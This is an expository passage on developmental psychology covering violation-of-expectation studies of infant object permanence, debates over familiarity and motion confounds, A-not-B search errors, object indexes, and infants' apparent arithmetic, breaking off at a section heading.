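The *violation-of-expectation method* tests what infants expect by comparing how long they look at possible and impossible events. The infant sits on a parent's lap in front of a small stage and usually sees some introductory events first. Two test events follow, often on alternate trials. One fits the expectation being tested and the other violates it. Observers who can see the infant but not the stage press a button whenever the infant looks at it. In the 1985 study, a trial ended after two minutes, or earlier if the infant looked away for two seconds in a row after looking for at least four seconds.

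The violation-of-expectation method grew out of habituation studies like those with the rod and block, which depend on infants' preference for new things. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, explain that a violation study depends instead on infants applying what they already know and looking for an explanation when an event contradicts it. The introductory trials can therefore serve several purposes, and some studies leave them out. Amy Needham and Baillargeon, for example, showed four-and-a-half-month-olds a gloved hand letting go of a box, either on a platform or in mid-air beside it. The box stayed in place both times, and infants looked longer when it hung in the air.

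Introductory trials can also show infants a fact that makes one test event impossible. In the introductory trials of a study of 11-month-olds, a medium-sized cylinder rolled down a ramp and knocked a toy bug halfway along a track. Infants then looked longer when a small cylinder knocked the bug to the end of the track than when a large one did. If the medium cylinder had instead knocked the bug to the end, infants looked equally long at both events.

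Other trials hint at how infants reason about hidden objects. Five-and-a-half-month-olds looked longer when a tall toy rabbit passed behind a screen without appearing in its high window than when a short rabbit did. The difference disappeared if they had first seen a tall rabbit standing on each side of the screen. They may have worked out that one rabbit went behind the screen and another came out.

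Longer looking never shows by itself that infants noticed something impossible. Margoni and Baillargeon stress in their review that the impossible event may simply be more eye-catching. A good control keeps the eye-catching feature and removes the impossibility. In the control for the study with the box in mid-air, a hand kept hold of the box, and infants looked equally long at the two positions. Another kind of control tests whether a cruder expectation could explain the same looking. Researchers can also alter the event in several ways and check whether looking changes as their explanation predicts.

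### The rotating screen

Baillargeon and colleagues tested object permanence together with the solidity principle in 21 infants aged 4 months 24 days to 5 months 26 days (mean 5 months 12 days). The infants first watched a wooden screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees like a drawbridge, starting flat with its free edge towards them, until they had habituated. Then a yellow box with red stars appeared behind the screen, which hid the box as it rose. In the possible event, the screen stopped after 120 degrees, where it would touch the box, and came back down. In the impossible event, it continued through the full 180 degrees, then returned and revealed the box intact. The illusion used a one-way mirror and a second, identical stage without a box, and switching the lights changed which stage the infants saw.

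Infants looked at the impossible full rotation for about 25 seconds and at the possible 120-degree rotation for about 14. Infants who had forgotten the hidden box should have looked longer at the 120-degree rotation, because it was new. Only an infant who represented the box could find the full rotation odd. In a control experiment, another 22 infants saw the same rotations with the box to one side, out of the screen's path, and had no overall preference.

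The evidence about infants of three and a half months comes from *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants* (Baillargeon, 1987), although people sometimes cite the earlier study for it. It applies only to the fast habituators, whose looking had halved within six or seven trials. Slow habituators took longer or never reached that point. The 1987 study used a taller box, which stopped the screen after 112 degrees, and control groups saw the screen with nothing behind it. A third experiment used a Mr. Potato Head toy, which was shorter than the box and stopped the screen after 135 degrees.

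| Infants, with mean age | Behind the screen | Full rotation (seconds) | Shorter rotation (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 infants, about 4½ months | Box | 29.2 | 17.7 |
| 12 infants, about 4½ months | Nothing | 15.1 | 16.2 |
| 9 fast habituators, nearly 4 months | Box | 23.8 | 14.7 |
| 11 slow habituators, nearly 4 months | Box | 23.5 | 27.7 |
| 7 fast habituators, nearly 4 months | Nothing | 17.1 | 19.8 |
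| 12 slow habituators, nearly 4 months | Nothing | 20.3 | 18.3 |
| 12 fast habituators, 3½ months | Toy | 22.0 | 14.2 |
| 12 slow habituators, 3½ months | Toy | 23.2 | 26.4 |

The result at four and a half months is clear. Among the younger infants, neither experiment found a difference for the group as a whole. Baillargeon divided the first group into fast and slow habituators after examining the data, which can easily produce a pattern by chance. The same division produced the same pattern in a new group, which makes chance less likely, but that experiment had no control group. The claim about infants under four months therefore depends on 21 fast habituators. The slow habituators, who were fussier during the test, may have been tired or may not have represented the box.

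### Familiarity and motion

The full 180-degree rotation was impossible with the box in the way, but it also involved more movement and was the one infants had just been watching. Susan Rivera, Ann Wakeley and Jonas Langer tested the effect of movement. Infants who had not been habituated looked longer at the impossible event. With no box present, other infants looked longer at a 180-degree rotation than at a 112-degree one. Rivera and colleagues concluded that infants just like to watch more motion.

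Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, argued for familiarity. Infants tend to prefer a familiar event until they have finished taking it in, and then they switch to preferring new ones. To separate this from surprise, the paper treats looking time as a sum. Let L be an infant's general level of looking. Let S be the effect of a change in the screen's rotation since habituation, B the effect of a change in whether a box is present, and P the effect of impossibility. Each effect is added when it applies and subtracted when it doesn't. After habituation to the full rotation without a box, the model gives:

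- impossible event: L − S + B + P
- possible event: L + S + B − P

The difference is 2(P − S). In the 1985 study it was about 10.7 seconds, so P − S was about 5.3 seconds. Surprise alone could explain this (P = 5.3, S = 0), but so could a preference for the familiar rotation (P = 0, S = −5.3). The original test events cannot distinguish these explanations.

Bogartz and colleagues habituated 12 infants to each of three events, then tested all 36 on four events. Whether a test event was possible explained almost none of the variation in looking time. The 12 infants who had the same habituation as in the 1985 study looked at the possible event for 18.7 seconds and the impossible one for 13.9. This reversed the original result, though the difference was not statistically significant. Infants also habituated to the impossible event as quickly as others did to possible ones, which would be odd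 if it surprised them. Those habituated to the short rotation with a box looked at the full rotation without one for 20.4 seconds, and those who saw these events in the opposite order looked for 18.7 seconds. Looking times would be roughly symmetrical like this if infants were simply comparing what they saw with what they remembered.

In a second experiment, 52 infants saw one of the rotations, without a box, either three or seven times. After three showings of the full rotation, S averaged −3.4 seconds, so these infants looked about seven seconds longer at full rotations than at short ones. After three showings of the short rotation, S was −4.3, and they looked longer at short ones. After seven showings, S was positive in both groups. The results are good evidence that familiarity matters, and they count against a general preference for motion. They are weaker evidence that impossibility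 has no effect, because data from 36 infants who saw each test event only once could easily fail to reveal a modest P.

Baillargeon replied that habituating infants to an impossible event may confuse them, that long habituation can be counterproductive, and that many other experiments suggest young infants represent hidden objects. Yuko Munakata pointed to the original control groups. In Bogartz, Cashon and colleagues (2000), *Reply to Baillargeon, Aslin, and Munakata*, the critics answered that a box to one side could have distracted infants from the screen, and that when there was no box, habituation to the full rotation could have cancelled an initial preference for it. But the infants who saw the box in the screen's path had received the same habituation, and they looked longer at the full rotation. A familiarity account still has to explain why a box in the way would matter. Perhaps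 a new object makes the scene harder to take in, so infants go back to looking at what is familiar, but then a box to one side should have had the same effect.

Critics also point out that the 1985 study's cycles differed in length, lasting 12 seconds in the impossible event and 8 in the possible one. The box was in view for two seconds of each cycle. Infants watched about two cycles of each event, so they may have been looking for as long as it took to see the box properly. This doesn't explain the results of the 1987 study, where the cycles lasted 10 and 9 seconds and the four-and-a-half-month-olds watched about 50% more cycles of the impossible event. The critics also object that the analyses treated repeated looks by one infant as independent, which makes results appear more certain than they are. For the main 1985 comparison, the test used 83 degrees of freedom, but they say it should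 have used 20.

The two sides also disagree about which infants look longer at the full rotation. Cara Cashon and Leslie Cohen showed eight-month-olds computer-animated versions of the events, with up to 20 habituation trials. Infants who never habituated preferred the full rotation, as the familiarity account predicts. In Baillargeon's studies, the infants who habituated quickly preferred it.

Another of Baillargeon's experiments avoids much of this argument. Infants of about six and eight months saw a toy car roll down a ramp, pass behind a screen and come out the other side. Before each run, they saw a box, either on or just beyond the car's track, in a spot the screen would hide. Infants looked longer when the box had been on the track. The car moved the same way in both events, so neither the amount of motion nor familiarity with the car's path can explain the difference. The infants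 must have remembered something about where the hidden box was.

### Other measures and later studies

Looking time does not always distinguish infants' response to an impossible event from their response to a new object. In *Investigating looking and social looking measures as an index of infant violation*, one group of infants saw a new object and another saw an object change impossibly into a different one. Both groups looked longer than they had at the end of habituation, and by about the same amount. Those who saw the impossible change also began to look more often at other people, so social looking may be a way to detect responses to violations that looking time does not show.

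Pupil size can be used to track infants' responses moment by moment. Sylvain Sirois and Iain Jackson measured it in ten-month-olds during a version of the rotating-screen task, showing both rotations with and without a box. They concluded that the infants were responding to what they saw on the stage rather than to the impossibility of the event. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) use this study to argue that a single total can hide when a response occurs, and they apply this point to tests of AI video models. A wider pupil is also ambiguous, however, because brightness and effort affect pupil size.

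Other findings are harder to explain as a passing preference for old or new displays. Jasmin Perez and Lisa Feigenson found that infants who responded most strongly at 11 months to an object passing through an obstacle also responded most strongly at 17 months to an object hanging without support. Their responses at 17 months predicted parents' reports of how much the children wanted explanations at age three, but not of how much they liked new things. Electrical recordings have also revealed brain activity that seems to reflect infants keeping an object in mind while it is out of sight.

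Researchers have pooled many violation studies in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of separate experiments. It is well established that infants look longer at many events that adults find surprising, but *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, which cites this work, describes the reason as still hotly debated. Combining studies cannot settle the debate if they share a confound. If 50 experiments all show the impossible event in a more familiar form, their average will include the same familiarity effect, only estimated more precisely. Experiments that vary the suspected cause, such as those by Bogartz and colleagues, are more informative.

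### Why infants search in the wrong place

Five-month-olds appear to represent a box hidden behind a screen, yet eight-month-olds don't lift a cloth to get a toy under it. Baillargeon, Li and colleagues (2009), in *An Account of Infants' Physical Reasoning*, attribute this to the demands of the search task. One suggestion, made in 1985, was that young infants cannot act on one object to make it possible to act on another. Infants begin to combine actions in this way at about the age when they begin to search for hidden objects.

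Poor planning cannot be the whole explanation for infants' failure to search for hidden objects. As Baillargeon acknowledged, infants of three or four months will pull a chain to shake a toy attached to its other end. Munakata and colleagues trained seven-month-olds to pull a towel or press a button to bring a toy within reach. The infants did so more often when they could see the toy through a transparent screen than when an opaque one hid it, although the action was the same. Poor planning also fails to explain the A-not-B error, since an infant who lifts the cover at A could also lift the one at B.

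Munakata proposes instead that memory for a hidden object comes in degrees. A weak memory may be enough to affect looking but too weak to guide a reach, especially when an old habit competes with it. Suppose several successful reaches have left a pull towards A with a strength of 3. Seeing the toy go under B creates a pull of strength 6, which halves every three seconds. An infant allowed to reach immediately reaches for B. After four seconds, the pull towards B has fallen to about 2.4, and the infant reaches for A. If a strength of 1 is enough for noticing that something is wrong, the same infant would still stare if somebody produced the toy from A.

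These numbers are invented, but real infants behave similarly. Adele Diamond found that the delay needed to produce the A-not-B error grew from under two seconds at seven and a half months to over ten seconds at twelve months. Ayesha Ahmed and Ted Ruffman found that infants who made the error looked longer when a toy hidden at B turned up at A.

Diamond put more weight on *inhibition*, the ability to hold back a habitual action. On this account, infants may know that the toy is at B but be unable to stop themselves reaching for A, because the parts of the frontal cortex that control such actions are immature. Diamond saw some infants look at B while reaching for A. Monkeys with damage to the corresponding region make similar errors. Inhibition does not explain why infants first search so late, because an infant who has never found the toy has no successful reach to hold back.

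Linda Smith and Esther Thelen proposed that the error arises because a reach depends on several influences that build up and fade over time, including the memory of earlier arm movements, the appearance of the two covers, and the delay. On their account, the error doesn't involve a belief about the toy. They produced the error without a hidden toy, by drawing infants' attention to one of two lids. They also found that ten-month-olds who sat for the A trials and stood for the B trial tended to search correctly, presumably because the new posture made the remembered movement less relevant. These results are hard to reconcile with Piaget's view that the error reveals what infants think about objects. But infants could reach to A for these reasons and still represent the toy at B.

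Another possibility is that looking and searching depend on separate systems. The lecture slides *On the Developmental Origins of Knowledge of Physical Objects* base this proposal on a comparison between covering an object and turning out the lights. Five-month-olds look longer at impossible events when a screen hides the object, but not when darkness does. However, they reach for objects in the dark but not for objects behind a barrier.

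A single memory that varies only in strength does not easily explain this reversal. If darkness leaves a stronger trace than a screen does, both looking and reaching should improve in the dark. The slides suggest that looking depends on object indexes, which are mental pointers that stay attached to objects as they move. These indexes survive a brief passage behind a screen but not darkness. Reaching depends on motor representations, which prepare a movement towards the object. These survive darkness, but a barrier blocks them. The indexes direct attention and guide actions already under way, but they cannot start a deliberate search.

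Munakata's account could be extended to explain part of the reversal, since a visible cover gives the infant something to look at that competes with the memory of the toy, but it would still need to explain why looking in the dark gives poor results. The separate-systems proposal fits both parts of the reversal, but it was designed to fit them, and it explains less about the effect of delay. The accounts also overlap more than the disputes over them suggest. An explanation based on a motor memory that fades and competes with a habit, sometimes unsuccessfully, would draw on several of them.

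### Toddlers and the hidden wall

Children still fail some search tasks well past the age at which infants look for covered toys. Neil Berthier, Rachel Clifton and colleagues showed children a ball rolling down a ramp behind a screen with four doors. A wall across the ramp stopped the ball, and the top of the wall was visible above the screen, so the ball had to be behind the door just before it. Most three-year-olds opened the correct door, but most two-year-olds did not. When Bruce Hood, Susan Carey and Sandeep Prasada dropped a ball behind a screen onto a shelf, two-year-olds often searched below the shelf, as if the ball had fallen through it. Spelke and colleagues had reported that four-month-olds looked longer when a screen rose to reveal a ball beneath such a shelf.

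The toddlers had not forgotten the ball, since they were looking for it, and they could open doors. Part of the difference must lie in what the two tasks require. In the looking task, the experimenter reveals where the ball ended up, and the infant only has to notice that it shouldn't be there. In the search task, the child has to work out where the ball is before seeing it, from the ball's path and the position of a mostly hidden wall, and then choose the matching door. In the shelf version, children may also have to resist a strong expectation that dropped things land at the bottom.

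Margoni and colleagues draw a related distinction in infants between *predictive* processing, in which an infant forms an expectation about the outcome before it occurs, and *integrative* processing, in which the infant checks after the outcome whether it fits what came before. Either can produce longer looking, and an infant may switch between them from one trial to the next. Only prediction helps a child choose a door, so a child could respond to violations of solidity for two years before being able to use solidity to find an object.

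### What longer looking allows us to attribute

Some explanations of the rotating-screen study don't require object permanence. Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore suggested that infants remember where the box was and notice a mismatch when the screen lies flat in that spot. This requires memory of the box, but not a representation of it as continuing to exist while hidden. Their suggestion doesn't fit the ramp experiment as well, because the infants never see an empty place where the box should be. The car's passage is odd only if the hidden box should have affected it. It is therefore reasonable to think that infants of about six months represent where a hidden object is, and that this limits what they expect visible objects to do. The evidence for infants under four months is much weaker.

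Attributing "surprise" to infants is riskier. Baillargeon and colleagues (2009) use the word to mean heightened attention and make no claim about what infants feel. The lecture slides propose that a conflict in the system of object indexes causes a feeling of surprise, which makes the infant look longer but does not reveal what is wrong. Similarly, an adult can feel that something about a room has changed without being able to say what. If infants are in a similar position, their looking would reflect an accurate record of the hidden box, but not a belief about the box that they could use for other purposes. The slides also raise the objection that infants might learn from such feelings where objects are, and should then search correctly.

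Looking-time studies also have a limit that no control group removes, which is that they measure a response to something the infant sees. An agent that predicted patches of brightness in a camera image well enough would also register a discrepancy if the screen swung through the place where a box-shaped patch had been. Infants' looking shows that their expectations depend on more than the current view, but not whether those expectations concern the box or only the views it would produce. An infant who pulls a cushion aside to reach a ball, and tries another way when that fails, gives somewhat better evidence that the goal is the ball itself.

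## Spatiotemporal continuity and being the same object

*Numerical identity* means being one and the same thing, as opposed to being exactly alike. An infant who pulls a cushion aside to get a ball back wants the ball that rolled there. Another ball from the same packet would be a different ball even if it looked exactly like the first. The first ball is still the same ball if it gets muddy and loses some air.

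Referring to a particular thing requires numerical identity, because likeness cannot distinguish between two things that match. Suppose somebody swaps the cat in the camera room for its twin while it is behind the sofa. The description "grey, four kilos, white paws" fits both cats, so a concept containing only this description could not be about the owner's cat in particular. Counting also depends on numerical identity. An agent whose goal is to have three animals in the room has to know whether the rabbit coming out from behind the sofa is one it has already counted.

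Xu and Carey (1996), in *Infants' Metaphysics*, use the philosophers' term *sortal* for a concept that determines what counts as one thing and whether it is the same thing over time. "How many are there in a pack of cards?" has no definite answer until somebody says whether to count cards, suits or molecules. When a caterpillar turns into a butterfly, it is still the same animal but no longer the same caterpillar. A car in a crusher follows an unbroken path through space and time, yet at some point the car is gone and only a lump of metal and plastic is left.

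Xu and Carey argue that "physical object" is itself a sortal, and the most general one. Its criteria, which concern only space and time, are the continuity and solidity principles and the rule that one object cannot be in two places at once. Leslie and Kaldy (2001) borrow a term from physics and say that such an object gets its identity from its unique "world line".

### The gap between two screens

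Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Spatiotemporal continuity, smoothness of motion and object identity in infancy*, tested whether four-month-olds use connected paths to decide how many objects they have seen. Two narrow screens stood 10 cm apart on a stage. Some infants watched a yellow cylinder go behind the left screen, cross the gap, go behind the right screen and come out at the far end. Others saw a cylinder go behind the left screen and, two seconds later, an identical one come out from behind the right screen, with nothing appearing in the gap. Once the infants had habituated, the experimenters removed the screens and alternated between showing one moving cylinder and showing two. A control group saw only these test displays.

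Two cylinders should have seemed new to infants who had taken the event to involve one, and one cylinder should have seemed new to those who had taken it to involve two. The table shows how much longer infants looked at two cylinders than at one, as a difference between logarithms of looking times. A negative figure means they looked longer at one cylinder.

| What infants had watched | First experiment (24 infants) | Second experiment (47 infants) |
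|---|---|---|
| A cylinder crosses the gap | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Nothing appears in the gap | −0.19 | 0.07 |
| No event before the test | 0.15 | 0.19 |

The second experiment removed a flaw in the first. In the original test, the single cylinder moved through the middle of the stage and the pair did not, so infants might have been matching patterns of movement. In the new test, the cylinders moved only at the sides.

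In both experiments, infants' preference for two cylinders over one was reliably greater when a cylinder had crossed the gap than when the gap had stayed empty. In the second experiment, all three groups looked longer at two cylinders on average, so the empty gap only weakened the preference. Infants who saw an empty gap differed from the control group only in the first experiment, and infants who saw the gap crossed differed from it only in the second. Spelke and colleagues therefore draw no strong conclusion about how many objects infants saw in either event. Wilcox and Schweinle (2003), in *Infants' use of speed information to individuate objects in occlusion events*, say that infants looked reliably longer at one cylinder after the empty gap, which is true only of the first experiment.

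Xu and Carey got a clearer result from ten-month-olds, using toy ducks and foam balls that stood still when the screens were removed. When nothing had appeared in the gap between the screens, 12 infants looked at one object for 9.3 seconds and at two for 7.5. Before they saw the event, the same infants had looked at one cup for 3.8 seconds and at two for 4.7.

Connected paths seem to matter more to infants than smooth ones. Spelke and colleagues also used a single wide screen, and a cylinder passed behind it in either the right amount of time for its speed or too little. In one version, the cylinder moved at 3.5 cm per second in the open but would have had to more than triple its speed while hidden to reappear when it did. The timing did not reliably affect whether infants preferred one cylinder or two, although with eight infants in each group, a modest effect could have gone undetected.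 It did affect adults' judgements.

Infants' eye movements follow the opposite pattern. When M. Keith Moore and colleagues showed five-month-olds nearly the same events, a wrong reappearance time disrupted the infants' tracking, but an empty gap did not. Spelke and colleagues suggest that infants use separate systems to follow a moving object with their eyes and to judge how many objects there are. If so, an infant's eyes could move smoothly from one cylinder to the next even while the infant registered that there were two.

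### Paths before kinds

Adults also use kinds to count objects. If a duck goes behind a screen and a ball comes out, an adult concludes that there are two objects, because ducks do not turn into balls. Xu and Carey tested whether infants do the same, using a toy duck and ball, and a toy truck and elephant. The toys in each pair came out in turn from opposite sides of one wide screen, which the experimenter then removed to reveal either one toy or two. In one condition, infants first saw both toys together, one on each side of the screen.

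Infants like looking at two different toys more than at one, so the test is whether expecting two toys cancels that preference. The table gives the results for groups of 16 infants. The last two rows come from a later experiment with bottles, balls, cups and books, which parents said their infants knew well.

| Infants and what they had seen | One toy revealed (seconds) | Two toys revealed (seconds) |
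|---|---|---|
| 10 months, no toys before the test | 8.3 | 11.7 |
| 10 months, toys one at a time | 7.3 | 10.3 |
| 10 months, both toys together first | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 10 months, familiar things one at a time | 6.9 | 10.7 |
| 12 months, familiar things one at a time | 8.7 | 7.7 |

Ten-month-olds who saw the toys one at a time behaved like infants who had seen nothing beforehand. One brief look at both toys together removed the preference, because one object cannot be in two places at once. By 12 months, the difference between a bottle and a ball was enough for infants to infer that there were two objects. Twelve-month-olds also reached into a box about twice after seeing two different toys come out of it in turn, and about once after seeing the same toy come out twice.

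As with the duck and shoe described earlier, the ten-month-olds had noticed that the toys differed. Their memory was not overloaded either, since they still failed in a version that gave them up to 14 long looks at the toys. Infants can evidently notice that two appearances differ without representing two objects. Xu and Carey could not tell whether the infants left the number of toys open or believed there was a single toy that was sometimes a duck and sometimes a ball.

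The same order of development appears when nothing is hidden. *Infants' ability to use object kind information for object individuation* (Xu, Carey and Welch, 1999) reports that ten-month-olds did not treat a cup perched on a shoe as two objects until they saw one move relative to the other. Twelve-month-olds did not need to see the movement. In the 1996 study, some ten-month-olds succeeded with toys shown one at a time, and they tended to know more of the toys' names than those who failed.

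Teresa Wilcox and Renée Baillargeon found that much younger infants can use features if the task is simpler. *Object individuation* (Wilcox, 1999) describes an experiment in which four-and-a-half-month-olds saw a green ball with coloured dots disappear behind one edge of a screen and a red box studded with silver thumbtacks come out at the other. The screen was either wide enough to hide both at once or too narrow. Infants looked longer when it was too narrow, which makes sense if they took the ball and the box for two objects that could not both fit behind it.

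*Object individuation in young infants* (Wilcox and Baillargeon, 1998) included a control condition in which a ball appeared on both sides of the screen, and there the screen's width made no reliable difference. Wilcox and Baillargeon consider whether infants in the ball-and-box condition were instead puzzled that the objects had to change course behind the narrow screen. But even then, the infants would still have represented two objects.

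Wilcox and Baillargeon attribute the conflict with Xu and Carey's results to the different demands of the tasks. With the narrow screen, an infant only has to check whether successive parts of one event are consistent. When the screen is removed to reveal one toy or two, the infant has to summarise the event that just ended and compare it with a new display. Wilcox later reported that infants use shape and size in the narrow-screen task at four and a half months, pattern at seven and a half, and colour only at eleven and a half.

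Features therefore help infants count objects before 12 months, so "paths first, kinds later" is too simple if it means that younger infants cannot use appearance at all. But infants can use evidence from paths in more tasks, and Cacchione, Schaub and Rakoczy (2013) describe it as the first kind of evidence infants rely on and the dominant kind in adults.

### Object files and object indexes

Research on adult vision offers a mechanism that would produce this pattern. In 1992, Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs proposed that the visual system opens an *object file* for each thing a person attends to, a temporary record of features such as colour and shape. The system finds the right file by the thing's position and recent path. The contents can change completely while the file stays open, as when a distant speck looks like a bird and then turns out to be a plane.

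The main evidence came from a letter-naming task. Two shapes appeared on a display with a letter in each. The letters vanished, the empty shapes moved to new places, and a letter appeared in one of the shapes. People named it faster if it had first appeared in that same shape than if it had first appeared in the other one. They had seen the letter in both cases, so the record of it must have travelled with the shape.

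Zenon Pylyshyn studied the *object index*, the mental pointer that connects such a record to its object, whatever the object's features. He compared it to a finger resting on a thing, or to the word "that". In his tracking task, people see perhaps eight identical crosses, four of which flash briefly. All eight then move at random, and when they stop, people can usually say which four had flashed. They could not do this by remembering a description of each cross, because the crosses looked alike and all of them moved.

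An index has a typical life history:

- **Assignment.** Something appears suddenly or moves against its background, and a free index attaches to it. A file may open at the same time, but it can be nearly empty.
- **Maintenance.** The index follows the thing along its path. If a surface disappears gradually at the edge of a screen, the index can wait for it to come out again.
- **Loss.** The thing splits or pours, shrinks to nothing in plain view, or stays away for too long. Brian Scholl and Pylyshyn found that adults tracked items well when the items slid behind invisible screens, but badly when the items shrank to a point and grew back at the same rate.

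When people judge whether something is the same object, its path can override its appearance, even if its appearance has obviously changed. Xu and Carey mention displays in which a red square and a green circle vanish and reappear at new positions. If each shape reappears closest to where the other one was, people see a square turn into a circle, because this involves the least movement. Van de Walle, Carey and Prevor (2000), in *Bases for object individuation in infancy*, give the everyday example of a toy robot that folds into a car in front of a child and remains the same toy.

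In 1998 Alan Leslie, Fei Xu, Patrice Tremoulet and Scholl used indexes to explain the infant findings. When the gap between two screens stays empty, the infant has to assign a second index, because the first one can't follow a connected path across. With a single wide screen, the infant can reuse the duck's index when the ball comes out. Differences in features regularly lead infants to assign a new index only towards the end of the first year. The narrow-screen results are a problem for this explanation, which has to allow that features can sometimes lead younger infants to assign a second index.

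### One doll and another doll

If infants assign an index to each hidden object, they may appear to do arithmetic. In *Addition and subtraction by human infants*, Wynn (1992) showed one group of five-month-olds a doll on a small stage. A screen came up to hide the doll, and the infants saw a hand put a second doll behind the screen. Another group saw two dolls, then the screen, then a hand taking one away. For both groups, the screen then dropped to reveal one doll or two.

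In the first experiment, with 32 infants, the addition group looked at one doll for 13.4 seconds and at two for 12.8. The subtraction group looked at one doll for 10.5 seconds and at two for 13.7. Both groups looked longer at the wrong answer, but the addition group's margin was only about half a second, and the statistical test compared the two groups. A replication with 16 infants gave the same pattern. In a third experiment, infants who had watched 1 + 1 looked at three dolls for 11.9 seconds and at two for 10.0, so they expected something more specific than a change from one. Wynn concluded that infants have true numerical concepts and that humans have an innate ability to do simple arithmetic.

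The looking pattern itself has been replicated fairly well. Simon, Hespos and Rochat (1995), in *Do infants understand simple arithmetic*, repeated it and found that infants reacted to impossible numbers even when the identity of the objects had changed. Bremner, Slater and colleagues (2017), in *Young infants' visual fixation patterns in addition and subtraction tasks*, found that 31 of 34 infants looked longer at the wrong number. Mean looking times were 17.8 seconds for the wrong number and 10.4 seconds for the right one. Moore and Cocas (2006), in *Perception Precedes Computation*, reproduced the effect with Wynn's own fairly lenient analysis, but a stricter one showed that boys did not behave as Wynn would have predicted.

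Critics suggested that infants prefer the display they saw at the start, which was one doll for addition and two for subtraction. Carey (2002), in *Evidence for numerical abilities in young infants*, answers with the two-screen studies. Infants in those studies saw only one object at a time before the test, whether or not it crossed the gap between the screens, so a preference for a familiar number could not explain why the two groups differed.

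It is harder to tell whether infants represent a *number*. In *What representations might underlie infant numerical knowledge*, Uller, Carey and colleagues (1999) describe an alternative in which infants have one mental file for each doll and no symbol for "two". On this account, infants represent that there is an object and another object, and they notice when the files and dolls don't match one to one.

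Bremner and colleagues tried to separate these accounts by recording where infants looked when 2 − 1 left two dolls on the stage. If infants prefer the familiar display, they should look equally at both dolls, since both were there at the start. They should also look equally at both if they are reacting to the wrong number, since the error involves the pair. If they use object files, they should look longer at the doll they saw the hand take away, since only that doll is out of place. Fifteen of 17 infants did so, compared with 10 of 17 who looked longer at the doll in the same position after a correct addition. Bremner and colleagues grant that infants who represented number might also look mostly at the extra doll, so the result favours object files but does not rule out number. Infants still react to wrong totals when the objects stand on a turning tray, so they do not seem to tie each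 object to a fixed spot.

Having only a few indexes would also explain the limits on infants' counting. Xu and Spelke (2000), in *Large number discrimination in 6-month-old infants*, discuss an experiment by Prentice Starkey and Robert Cooper in which infants could tell two dots from three but not four from six. The ratio is the same in both cases, so infants using a general sense of approximate quantity should have found them equally hard. Starkey and Cooper inferred a mechanism that handles at most three items. Adults in Pylyshyn's task can track about four, and somewhat more if the items move slowly. Xu and Spelke found that six-month-olds could nevertheless distinguish 8 dots from 16, which suggests a separate system that estimates large numbers without picking out individual dots.

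### Pointing without describing

Melissa Kibbe and Leslie tested whether infants can keep an index to an object after forgetting the object's features. Six-month-olds watched an experimenter hide two objects of different shapes, one after the other, behind separate screens. Infants this age have difficulty remembering the object hidden first. When its screen was lifted, they did not look longer if the other shape was there instead, so they had apparently forgotten what the first object looked like. They did look longer if nothing was there.

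These infants seem to have remembered that there was an object but not what it was like. Alternatively, their memory may have been so faint that they noticed only big changes, and an empty stage is a bigger change than a new shape. They might also have remembered that the place was occupied without remembering a particular object there. Still, the experiment shows that infants can expect to find something after forgetting the features that distinguished it.

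No list of sensory features can follow an object this way. "Red, round and 6 cm across" applies to every matching ball, and stops applying to the original once somebody paints it blue. Adding a position makes the list unique only until the ball rolls away. To update the position correctly, the system already has to know which ball moved, and it uses the index to keep track of that.

Ramiro Glauer and Frauke Hildebrandt object that infants may be responding to features, because every visible difference in number brings some difference in features. The two-screen events, for example, differ in whether any yellow appears in the gap. They also argue that indexes cannot explain how the mind divides a scene into objects, because there must already be objects for the indexes to attach to.

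*Ramiro's Challenges*, a set of lecture slides, replies that the experiments were meant to test competing hypotheses, not to make a feature-based explanation logically impossible. The slides add that the object principles describe how the system divides a scene into objects. It starts from the layout and motion of surfaces and looks for boundaries and identities over time that would make the principles true. This is a reasonable answer, but it means that edges and movements determine where an index goes. So the claim that an index does not describe its object should cover only what the index stays with afterwards.

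An index can also track the wrong sort of thing. The crosses in Pylyshyn's task are shapes on a monitor, and people track them easily. An agent could in principle index patches of brightness in its camera image in the same way, so an index's ability to follow something is not enough for reference.

### Two identical balls behind a screen

Suppose two identical balls roll towards each other at 20 cm per second and disappear at the same moment behind opposite edges of a screen 60 cm wide. Three seconds later, a ball comes out at each edge. The balls may have passed each other, one slightly further back than the other, each travelling 60 cm. Or they may have collided in the middle and bounced back at the same speed, each travelling 30 cm in and 30 cm out. Both events would take three seconds and look the same from the front.

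The infant or agent saw both balls at once before they disappeared, so its two indexes show that at least two balls took part. With the expectation that hidden things still exist, it can also predict that two balls will be there if somebody lifts the screen early. But the indexes do not show which ball is which. Each ball has a connected path to either edge, so continuity does not determine whether the balls passed each other. Solidity rules out passing only if the balls share a single narrow track.

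The balls look the same, so appearance can't tell them apart either. Both stories predicted this view, so seeing it doesn't change the odds between them, as with the two models of the camera room. If an index must go to one ball, the choice has to rest on something other than the evidence. Adults tend to favour the smoother path and see the balls pass, unless they hear a click at the moment of contact. The wide-screen experiments suggest that four-month-olds may not have even this preference.

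The index may also be worse at keeping track of which object is which than the simple picture implies. Pylyshyn later gave each target in his tracking task its own label at the start. People who could still pick out all the targets at the end often could not say which was which, such as which one had started in the corner, apparently because they had mistaken one target for another along the way.

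A scratch on one ball would show whether the balls had passed or bounced, provided the observer remembers the scratch and assumes that scratches stay on the same ball. A view from above would also show this. Without either, the observer should leave the question open, as people do when they pass a leaf on the way to class and see a similar one in the same place on the way back. Xu and Carey use this example to show that adults can understand the difference between one leaf and two without having the evidence to decide which they saw. An agent that stored only lists of features would have the same list whether the balls had passed or bounced, so it could not represent the difference.

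## Whether expectations about objects are innate or learned

An object index that stays with a hidden ball is useful only if hidden balls move along connected paths. Infants may be born expecting this, or they may learn it by watching. Studies of four-month-olds can't show which, because babies have had several hundred hours of visual experience by the age of two months, according to *How Infants Learn About the Visual World* (Johnson, 2010). In that time, they could have seen many objects pass behind others and reappear.

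### Content, learning machinery and attention

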